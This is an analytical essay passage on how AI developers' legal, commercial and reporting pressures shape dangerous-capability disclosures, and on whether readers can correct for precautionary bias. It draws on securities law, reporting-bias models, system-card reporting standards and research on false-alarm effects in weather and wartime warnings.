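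The law may affect how developers write their policies more than how they write their results. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by committing to demanding action at a precise threshold than by promising to consider the evidence carefully, which is a promise that is almost impossible to break. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, which leaves it freer to be ambitious in the voluntary one. But the ban on misleading statements isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it could also apply to a voluntary risk report.

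The two documents also use "catastrophic risk" differently. Under SB 53, it includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the statutory definition to its compliance documents. A rating of "very low" could therefore be right in Anthropic's sense even if the chance of an attack that kills 60 people were much higher. Readers who know only the legal definition would be falsely reassured, even though nobody had understated or overstated the danger.

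New York's RAISE Act will add little on this point. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in their safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

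### Safety margins in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring caution. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for when a risk is acceptable and apply them with a safety margin. The margin must account for improvements to the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full capabilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments and safeguards that might fail.

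These margins apply to the decision whether to go ahead. The code also requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and detailing the margin it used. The specimen entry for Larch, which lists the best estimate and the margin separately, would suit such a report. A developer that reported only the total would have applied the margin without explaining it.

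So the code supports neutral reporting combined with cautious decisions. The AI Act adds some pressure for accuracy, because the European Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But the code only requires developers to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. The public may therefore hear that a developer restricted a model without learning how much of the decision was based on evidence and how much on a safety margin.

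### Liability for a registration statement

Securities law carries much larger penalties. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business and the risks to it, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. The SEC doesn't vouch for these documents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Much of the pressure to be accurate comes instead from the threat of lawsuits.

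Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

Suppose Larch's developer leaves a serious danger out of its registration statement and sells 100 million shares at $50 each. When the danger becomes public, the price falls to $30. The buyers can claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion in total, which is 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The developer can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

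Most judgements about dangerous capabilities are opinions, for which the Supreme Court set special rules in *Omnicare* in 2015. An opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research. Saying so in a registration statement would have been risky, because the company called a more than twofold speed-up plausible in its private report.

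Companies respond to this liability by listing everything that could go wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) noted that the October filing even mentioned "existential risk to humanity". But a long list isn't necessarily a strong warning, and readers who find existential risk among 90 pages of business risks may reasonably take it for legal boilerplate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones.

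### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic changed its description of its research threshold twice in 15 days. Zinner records that in October the company warned it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

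Court rulings may partly explain the first change. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a suit against Facebook over filings that described misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already happened. A company takes a similar risk if it writes only that it might miss an acceleration when it has already missed one.

Outsiders were also challenging the phrase "may imminently meet". METR published its assessment on November 5. The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She wrote in her own name, not METR's, and had not seen the unredacted report. The filing changed four days later. The timing doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change, since Anthropic may have been working on its determination for weeks.

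The threshold is higher than it sounds. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind its models by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to achieve this. Better software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If software improvements depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, and the computing power stays the same, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Her estimate is higher because the easiest discoveries are made first. An investor who takes "doubling" to mean that each engineer gets twice as much done would badly underestimate what Anthropic had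 announced.

Declaring the threshold met on the basis of expectations is like a bank booking an expected loss. In 2008, banks that waited for missed payments recognised their losses too late. A developer that waits for benchmark scores also risks acting too late, because the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can measure the result. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Declaring it met therefore followed the rule as written and need not have been a decision to err toward reporting danger.

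But a bank records only part of the loan as a loss and doesn't list the borrower as having defaulted, whereas Anthropic applied the whole label. That is closer to how a firm accounts for a lawsuit it will probably lose, where it records the loss in full. The bank also looks ahead a fixed period, while Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how far in the future an expected change can be. A developer that expected the pace to double in 2030 could claim to have met the threshold already.

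Investors also had little evidence to check the forecast against. As Zinner points out, the filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. The filing did state that the determination rested on expectations rather than observed results, so it is much less likely to mislead than a bare "met" would have been.

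Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company apparently disclosed one of its most important safety judgements to the public through a document written for investors, where the law penalises omissions heavily.

### Suing over too much pessimism

Investors rarely have grounds to sue over exaggerated danger. If Larch's developer had exaggerated the danger and sold shares worth $50 for only $40, buyers would have gained $10 a share when the fear passed, and Section 11 compensates only buyers who lose money. The developer would have raised $1 billion less because of its own exaggeration.

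The Supreme Court considered almost the same complaint in *Blue Chip Stamps* (1975). An antitrust settlement had required a company to offer shares cheaply to retailers. One retailer alleged that the company wrote a gloomy prospectus to put them off, so that it could sell the leftover shares to the public at a higher price. The court held that people who had neither bought nor sold shares couldn't sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud, however misleading the prospectus. Shareholders who sell because of a false warning can sue under that rule, but they must prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless.

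The law therefore pushes companies to disclose too much danger, much as fear of litigation pushes accountants toward conservatism. The push weakens when a warning also makes the company look more valuable. Investors might pay $60 a share for Larch's developer because it says Larch can break into almost any network. If Larch turns out to be mediocre and the shares fall to $40, those investors have an ordinary claim that the company overstated its product.

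The research threshold belongs in this category. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Safety researchers would read an announcement that the threshold has been met as a warning, but a shareholder could read it as news that the plan is working. An accountant would call that an expected gain, which a conservative firm would not record until it was practically certain.

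## Whether readers can correct for a known bias

These legal and commercial pressures would matter less if readers could correct for the resulting bias. If Larch's developer always adds 0.09 to its best estimate and publishes that rule, readers can subtract 0.09 from a reported 0.91 to recover the estimate of 0.82. A published margin of 0.15 would do no more harm, because readers would subtract that instead.

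Subtracting the margin doesn't work if the developer chooses it separately for each model. Suppose the developer adds anything from 0 to 0.18 without explaining why. A reader who sees a reported score of 0.91 and knows that the margin averages 0.09 can conclude only that the best estimate lies between 0.73 and 0.91. That range runs from below the developer's warning line of 0.80 to above the 0.90 it considers dangerous.

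### When investors don't know the manager's motive

Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled this problem for company accounts in 2000, and Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, a set of lecture slides, works through their equations. A manager privately learns the firm's earnings, e, and publishes a report, r = e + b, where b is the bias. Investors see only r, and use it to set the share price, P. The manager chooses b to maximise

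xP − cb²/2

The cost of distorting the report depends on c, which investors know. The manager's motive is x, which is positive for a manager who is about to sell shares and wants a high price, and negative for one who is about to buy and wants a low price. Investors don't know x itself, only that it has an average of μ and a standard deviation of s.

In equilibrium the manager adds a bias of b = βx/c, and investors set a price of P = βr + α. The constant α removes the average bias. The slope β shows how strongly investors react to the report, and it satisfies

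β = V / (V + N + (β/c)²s²)

V is the variance of the firm's true value, and N is the variance of the ordinary noise in its earnings. The last term in the denominator comes entirely from investors' uncertainty about the motive. If they know the motive, s is zero, so the term disappears and β is the same as for an honest report.

For example, measure money in units of $10 million, and let V = 1, N = 0 and c = 1. If everyone knows that x is 1, then β is 1 and the manager inflates every report by $10 million. Investors subtract $10 million and value the firm correctly. The manager gains nothing from the inflation, but if the manager reported honestly, investors would still subtract $10 million and undervalue the firm.

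Now suppose that x still averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 2. The equation gives β = 0.5, so the average inflation falls to $5 million. But the bias in any one report now has a standard deviation of $10 million, the same as that of the firm's value. Investors can subtract the average bias, but the report still leaves half the variance in value unexplained, so the bias does much more damage than before despite being smaller on average.

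Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues also explain that investors who don't know a manager's incentives precisely can't work out the bias in the manager's report, so the manager can add noise to it. Some evidence supports this. After American rules introduced in 2006 made companies disclose more about executives' pay, investors reacted more strongly to earnings reports from the affected firms than to those from other firms, mainly when the firms were profitable.

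AI developers' motives are probably harder to infer than a manager's. A developer may want a model to look safe so that it can release it quickly, or powerful so that customers will buy it, and the balance can change from one model to the next. Someone who reads that a model "may cross" a threshold can't tell which motive influenced the wording. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, reports also become less informative as distortion gets easier, and choosing between two defensible descriptions of an ambiguous test takes almost no effort. Unlike the investors in that model, readers of system cards don't know the average bias either.

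One argument for fixed rules is that readers can correct for them. If a developer publishes a precautionary rule and applies it to every model, readers need to know the rule but not the motive. It is much harder to correct for a developer that leans toward reporting danger case by case, even with equally good intentions.

### Three models under one label

Readers can't reverse a conservative reporting rule, even a fixed and public one, if it gives different results the same label. They can subtract a known margin of 0.09 from a reported number, but they can't recover a probability from the label "cannot be ruled out".

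In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every decision they might face. He showed that this is true exactly when the second source can be produced from the first by removing detail or adding noise. Half of this result is easy to see, because a reader with the full report can always ignore the probabilities and decide from the labels alone, so the full report can't leave her worse off than the labels would.

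Whether the blurring hurts depends on the reader. Suppose three models have a 2%, 30% and 90% chance of being dangerous, and a reader is equally likely to be deciding about any of them. The developer can't show that any of them is safe, so it reports that danger "cannot be ruled out" for all three. The table gives the expected loss from restricting each model or leaving it alone, counting one false alarm as a loss of 1.

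| Chance of danger | Restrict it | Leave it, if a miss costs 50 | Leave it, if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 15.00 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 45.00 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.59 | 20.33 | 0.41 |

A reader for whom a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should restrict all three models, though the decision is very close for the first. She would do the same if she saw only the label, so knowing the probabilities would not help her.

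A reader for whom both errors cost 1 should restrict a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. With the probabilities, he leaves the first two models alone and restricts the third, for an expected loss of

(0.02 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.14

With the shared label, he has to treat the three models alike. Their average chance of being dangerous is (2% + 30% + 90%) / 3, or about 41%. His average loss is 0.41 if he leaves them all alone and 0.59 if he restricts them all, so he leaves them alone. That loss is almost three times what it was before, and all of the increase comes from the model with a 90% chance of being dangerous. The label was meant as a precaution, but it led him to leave the most dangerous model alone even though he interpreted it correctly.

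Blackwell's result is a strong argument for publishing probabilities, but it doesn't favour a neutral label over a conservative one. Suppose the developer can publish only a warning or nothing. If it warns above 50%, it flags only the third model, and if it warns above 10%, it flags the second and third. Neither report can be produced by adding noise to the other, so which one is better depends on the reader. If a miss and a false alarm each count as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.14 with the higher cutoff and 0.27 with the lower one. If a miss counts as 5 instead, the lower cutoff is better, with an expected loss of 0.30 against 0.57.

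The result also assumes a single rational reader who decides alone. Publishing more can do harm if an attacker reads the same report, or if the developer runs fewer tests because it must publish every result. These are reasons to withhold some details of a test, but they seldom justify withholding a probability. For example, an attacker learns little from reading "30%" instead of "cannot be ruled out".

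### When every new model gets the label

Giving every new model the same label hides change over time, as a bank's hidden reserve does. If four successive models have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of being over a threshold, readers will see "cannot be ruled out" four times, even though the probability has quadrupled.

*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 safeguards equivalent to ASL-3, the level it first applied to Opus 4. Google DeepMind took precautionary measures with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it placed both below its main threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. From these safeguards alone, readers could not have told whether either company's models were becoming more dangerous.

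Readers could learn a little from the text around the label. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without its safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 in abilities relevant to biological risk, and it had judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6. This ranks the three models but doesn't show how far apart they are. Anthropic also judged that Opus 4.8 did not cross its higher threshold, for novel weapons. A second threshold restores some information, but a model can improve a great deal between the two thresholds without its label changing.

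### Did investors see through conservative accounts?

Investors should be good at correcting for bias because they have money at stake, the accounting rules are public, and professional analysts study the figures. Stephen Penman and Xiao-Jun Zhang tested how well investors do this in *Accounting Conservatism, the Quality of Earnings, and Stock Returns* (2002).

They studied distortions such as the jump in profit after a firm cuts its research budget. Suppose a firm has spent $100 million a year on research for a long time and then cuts this to $60 million. Because it deducts research spending immediately, its profit jumps by $40 million. If it had spread the cost of each year's research over five years, the expense would have fallen by only $8 million in the first year. The other $32 million of the jump comes from the accounting rule and won't last. A firm that increases its research spending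 looks less profitable than it is.

Penman and Zhang estimated how much value each firm's accounts left out in this way. They counted research, advertising, and inventories valued by a method that leaves old and usually low costs on the balance sheet. Dividing the total by the firm's net operating assets gave a score for how conservative its accounts were. They then compared this score with the firm's score a year earlier and with the industry norm. A falling score was a sign that the firm was drawing down its hidden reserves, which inflated its current profit.

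These measures predicted changes in profitability, which suggests that the distortion was real and temporary. They also predicted share returns. Anyone could have calculated the measures from published accounts, so if investors had corrected for the distortion, share prices should already have reflected the correction. Penman and Zhang concluded that investors did not appreciate how conservative accounting and changes in investment together make profits misleading.

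The evidence from returns is less conclusive than the evidence from profits. Firms that are increasing their investment may also be riskier, and their shares may earn more for that reason. But if the conclusion is right, readers failed to correct for the bias even though the rule that caused it was public and they had a strong reason to try.

The rule was constant in this case, but its effect changed with the firm's spending. A precautionary label has the same weakness, because it depends on how much the developer tests. Suppose Larch's developer reports a model as "over" unless the whole interval around its score is below 0.85. With 120 problems, a score of 0.74 has an interval from 0.66 to 0.82, so the label is "under". With only 30 problems, the same score has an interval from about 0.58 to 0.90, so the label is "over". A reader who knew the rule but not the number of problems could easily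 think the second label meant a more dangerous model, when the developer had only tested it less.

### What readers need and what system cards contain

To correct for a developer's caution, readers need to know what it tested, how hard it tried to draw out the model's capabilities, how people do on the same problems, and which results would have changed its conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed a standard for reporting such details about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report can earn zero, half a point or a full point on each of 28 criteria. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest and complete account of a bad test.

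Several of the standard's criteria would help a reader identify a bias. Under one, the developer states which scores would show that a model has or lacks an ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In the standard's example answer, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has them. A reader who knows this can see how lopsided the rule is. Other criteria cover the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Anthropic's February 2026 report omitted five doubtful answers from a survey of 16 staff, and those answers would count as such a disagreement.

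However, none of the 28 criteria covers whether the developer deliberately biased its results, or by how much. A card could meet all of them and still leave readers to guess how much of a classification was a safety margin, unless it stated that margin separately, as in the specimen entry for Larch.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports then available. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies could object. The table gives some of the results.

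| Item | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question from any benchmark | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
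| Concrete conditions that would overturn the conclusion | No | No | No |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports, and eight were fully met by at least one. Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. But no report even partly met the other seven, which cover some of the details that matter most for correcting a bias. Readers need the elicitation details to estimate how far a score understates the model's ability, and they can't tell where the developer set its threshold unless the report says what would have led to a different conclusion.

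Small omissions changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the comparison on the virology test favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.

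OpenAI's choice of test format hid a difference between two models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's designers recommend a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have had a ceiling near 59%. If so, readers couldn't use its scores to tell the two models apart, much as they couldn't if both models had the same label.

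These three reports can't represent the whole industry, and all of them were published before the standard. Reed and colleagues also left out red-teaming and trials with human participants, which mattered a great deal in some decisions, including the one on Opus 4. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

Readers can correct for a bias in a risk label more easily when the system card includes the results behind it. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examined OpenAI's "medium" risk rating for GPT-4o's persuasive abilities. OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance. The model's text crossed only marginally from low to medium, and its voice stayed low. Anyone who reads that section of the card can see both results behind the single rating. Samadi worries that the category spreads more easily than the qualification, which is a problem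 for readers who never open the card.

### Missing numbers and changing rules in 2026

Readers still seem to lack much of the information they need to correct for a bias. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt or the token limit, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none. Most of the collected results concern ordinary abilities rather than dangerous ones, so these figures describe how the field reports results in general.

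Readers could estimate a developer's bias without such details if an outsider had run the same tests. If a developer's published scores were always 0.05 below an independent laboratory's, readers could add 0.05 back. But Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. An outsider with access to the private evidence could make the correction for everyone, but a developer can limit this too, as Anthropic did with its redactions in METR's assessments.

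Correcting for bias is difficult for biological weapons partly because nobody has the unbiased estimate that readers would want to recover. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use similar wording for their lower thresholds, and proposed a common minimum based on simulation. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon, with an interval for their uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates thousands of times. A model would reach the minimum if at least a tenth of the simulated scenarios put the attacker's chance of success above, for instance, twice what it would be without the model. This rule errs toward treating models as dangerous, but readers could correct for that if they had the full set of simulated results. However, the estimates needed for the hardest stages don't yet exist.

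Developers also revise the rules that readers would use to interpret a label. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety policies. For eight revisions, the developer had published some account of what it had changed. Zhu counted 392 material changes in those eight revisions, and readers could not fully identify 64% of them from the developer's account. About half of that 64% did fall under a general description of the kind of thing that had changed. The accounts left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

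One of the changes was to a threshold. Google DeepMind had defined a level of concern as AI substantially accelerating research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new definition refers only to "historical rates", without a multiple or dates, although the announcement described the levels as sharper. If a report now says that a model has reached this level, two readers can infer quite different speeds, and someone comparing it with an older report may think that the definition is the same.

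Zhu's percentages depend on difficult judgements about whether an account identifies a change. All the coders except Zhu were language models, and some agreed only moderately with the final codes on this question. The policies' wording is public, so readers can compare two versions line by line. Anthropic makes this easy for most revisions by publishing a marked-up copy. It didn't do so for version 3, its largest revision, and Zhu could not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes from the company's explanation.

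## Whether false alarms make readers stop listening

If readers can't correct for a developer's lean toward caution, they may stop paying attention to its warnings. Some may discount the warnings because the developer has been wrong before. Others may tire of warnings even when each one was reasonable. More accurate reports would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

Discounting a developer's warnings after false alarms can be harmless. Suppose a developer has labelled 40 models as dangerous and only 10 of them were. A regulator who knows this should read the next label as a 25% chance of danger. If she thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, she will still act, because she only needs the chance of danger to be above about 2%. False alarms do harm when people discount a warning by more than its record justifies, or stop noticing it. The best evidence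 on how often this happens comes from studies of storm warnings and wartime alerts, not AI reports.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The proportion varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether tornadoes harm more people where it is higher. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for storm strength and other differences. Tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

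False alarms mattered about as much as how early the warning came. Simmons and Sutter therefore doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

This study has the advantage of counting deaths, but it doesn't show anyone ignoring a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of severe weather how they had responded. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. But a county's actual record did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, so if they were discounting the warnings, they weren't doing it by keeping count of false alarms. The weather service doesn't tell the public when a warning was false, or why.

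A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken precautions. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who shelter remember the times it proved unnecessary. After a false alarm, 44% expected to be more critical of future warnings, but 58% expected to be more likely to listen and follow directions.

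A moderate effect still seems more likely than none. The surveys relied on people's memory of a past tornado, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, which left less variation to study.

Cutting false alarms can also mean missing more real dangers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. If each warning covers at most one tornado, that means about 67 fewer false alarms for every 100 tornadoes, but 17 more tornadoes without a warning. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the weather service and a weaker intention to respond. A developer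 that plays down a danger to protect its credibility may therefore lose credibility if the danger proves real.

### Salting the roads

Experiments can control false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. Salt cost $1,000 a night and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. The details are in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which analysed data from 354 participants.

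A computer advised the students when to salt, using a different cutoff for each group. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of a freeze. The table gives the results over 60 nights, with trust averaged across both halves. The losses are expected costs per night, so chance differences in the weather don't affect them.

| Computer advises salt from | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Trust (1 to 6) | Loss, advice only | Loss, advice and probability |
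|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.33 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.63 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.74 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.76 | $1,042 | $997 |

The 10% cutoff, the closest to conservative reporting, produced the least trust and the worst decisions. Part of the reason is that the advice itself was worse. Someone who followed it exactly would have lost about $43 a night more than someone who followed the 20% advice, which is more than the actual difference in losses between the two groups. The trust ratings are therefore better evidence of a cry-wolf effect than the losses.

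Among students who saw only advice, raising the cutoff from 20% to 30% saved about $16 a night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping the cutoff at 20% and adding the probability to the advice saved about $59, and students followed the advice more closely. This supports neutral reporting, at least for people who make the same decision many times and soon learn the result.

But probabilities can also make people too relaxed. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was barely worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was about 17–23%. In that range, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. People may well also dismiss a 2% chance that a model could help start an epidemic. Students in those experiments made the best decisions when they were given both the probability and the advice. The specimen summary for Larch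 similarly gives both the one in five chance and the decision to add safeguards.

### Tiring of warnings

The clearest evidence of fatigue comes from Ukraine, where a phone app warns civilians of impending attacks. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts. The working paper, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, describes using location data from 17 million devices to see whether people sought shelter. People responded quickly, but less so as the war went on. Neither the accuracy of the alerts nor changes in how people sheltered could explain the decline. The response was weakest after a long state of emergency.

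Even so, the researchers credited the public's response to the alerts with preventing 35–45% of casualties. They estimated that a sustained response could have prevented another 8–15% in the later periods, and found that government reminders of the danger could strengthen the response.

In *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025) found that during the February 2024 wildfires in Chile, the first text messages set off an immediate evacuation and later ones had less effect. This may not be fatigue, because some people had already left when the later messages arrived.

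Explaining a warning seems to help keep people responsive despite false alarms. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding, as long as they understand why the warning was issued. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness, but notes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms have become less effective over time.

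The earlier example of 100 models shows how much inattention would cancel the benefit of a cautious label. Among readers who took silence for safety, warning only above a 50% chance of danger led to a loss of 183, and warning above 2% led to a loss of 60. The lower cutoff produced 40 warnings, of which 30 were false, the same proportion as for tornadoes. If readers ignored all 40, they would miss ten more dangerous models, at a cost of 500, and avoid 30 false alarms. If they ignore a share q of the warnings at random, the loss is

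60 + 500q − 30q = 60 + 470q

This reaches 183 when q is about 26%. The cautious label is therefore better unless it leads readers to ignore more than a quarter of the warnings, assuming they would heed every warning under the stricter rule. The weather studies don't show whether readers of system cards would ignore that many.

### A forecaster that overstated small chances of rain

Some people may prefer a source that leans toward caution. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the American broadcaster's forecasts with the weather at 42 places over 14 months. Short-range forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain were about right. But when the broadcaster gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, it rained only 5.5% of the time, or on about 271 occasions instead of the expected 986.

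Bickel and Kim suspected the editing software. When forecasters changed a description such as "partly cloudy", a program adjusted the probability to match, apparently treating all chances below 30% as much the same. A passage quoted in *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) suggests a commercial motive, since people blame the forecaster for a ruined picnic but don't mind a nice day after a forecast of rain. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, admitted that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to hurry to fix an error its customers like.

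Exaggerating low chances of rain may have kept customers without helping them. People notice when they get wet, but they seldom find out that a picnic they cancelled would have been fine. The exaggeration was also hard to correct for because it affected only the low forecasts. Someone who learned that a 20% forecast meant about a 5% chance of rain, and so divided every forecast by four, would turn an accurate 60% into 15%. If a developer exaggerated only the smallest dangers, readers who adjusted for this could similarly end up dismissing its serious warnings.

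### From GPT-2 to the critics of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent text, but published only a small version because it feared uses such as fake news and spam. OpenAI said of this choice that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Many people remembered only that OpenAI had called the model too dangerous to release. The company published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 soon looked primitive, and the episode became an easy example for anyone who thought AI companies exaggerated.

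Later warnings gave critics more examples. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The biology precautions followed in 2025, and the restricted release of Mythos Preview in 2026. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) argued that the companies had been announcing imminent disasters for years and that none had happened. Jones suspected a commercial motive, but also thought AI might help build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. Jones worried that constant exaggeration was making those dangers harder to take seriously.

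The essay mixes several kinds of claim. A prediction that AI might kill everyone within ten years can't be judged a false alarm after one year, though it may have had little evidence behind it. A system card's claim about what a model can do now is much easier to check. A developer's accuracy on one kind of claim is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other, although readers who distrust the company may not separate them.

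Jones believes the public is growing more suspicious, but cites no survey of trust in the companies' warnings. The essay cites a figure of 89% public support for regulation, but this can't show whether suspicion is growing, since some people may want regulation because they believe the warnings and others because they distrust the companies. A better survey would question the same people before and after a warning proved mistaken, and check whether they acted differently on the next one.

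### Judging a precaution afterwards

Forecasters can check a tornado warning because people who take shelter don't stop the tornado. A warning about a dangerous AI capability is harder to check because the developer's safeguards might stop an attack. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried to attack.

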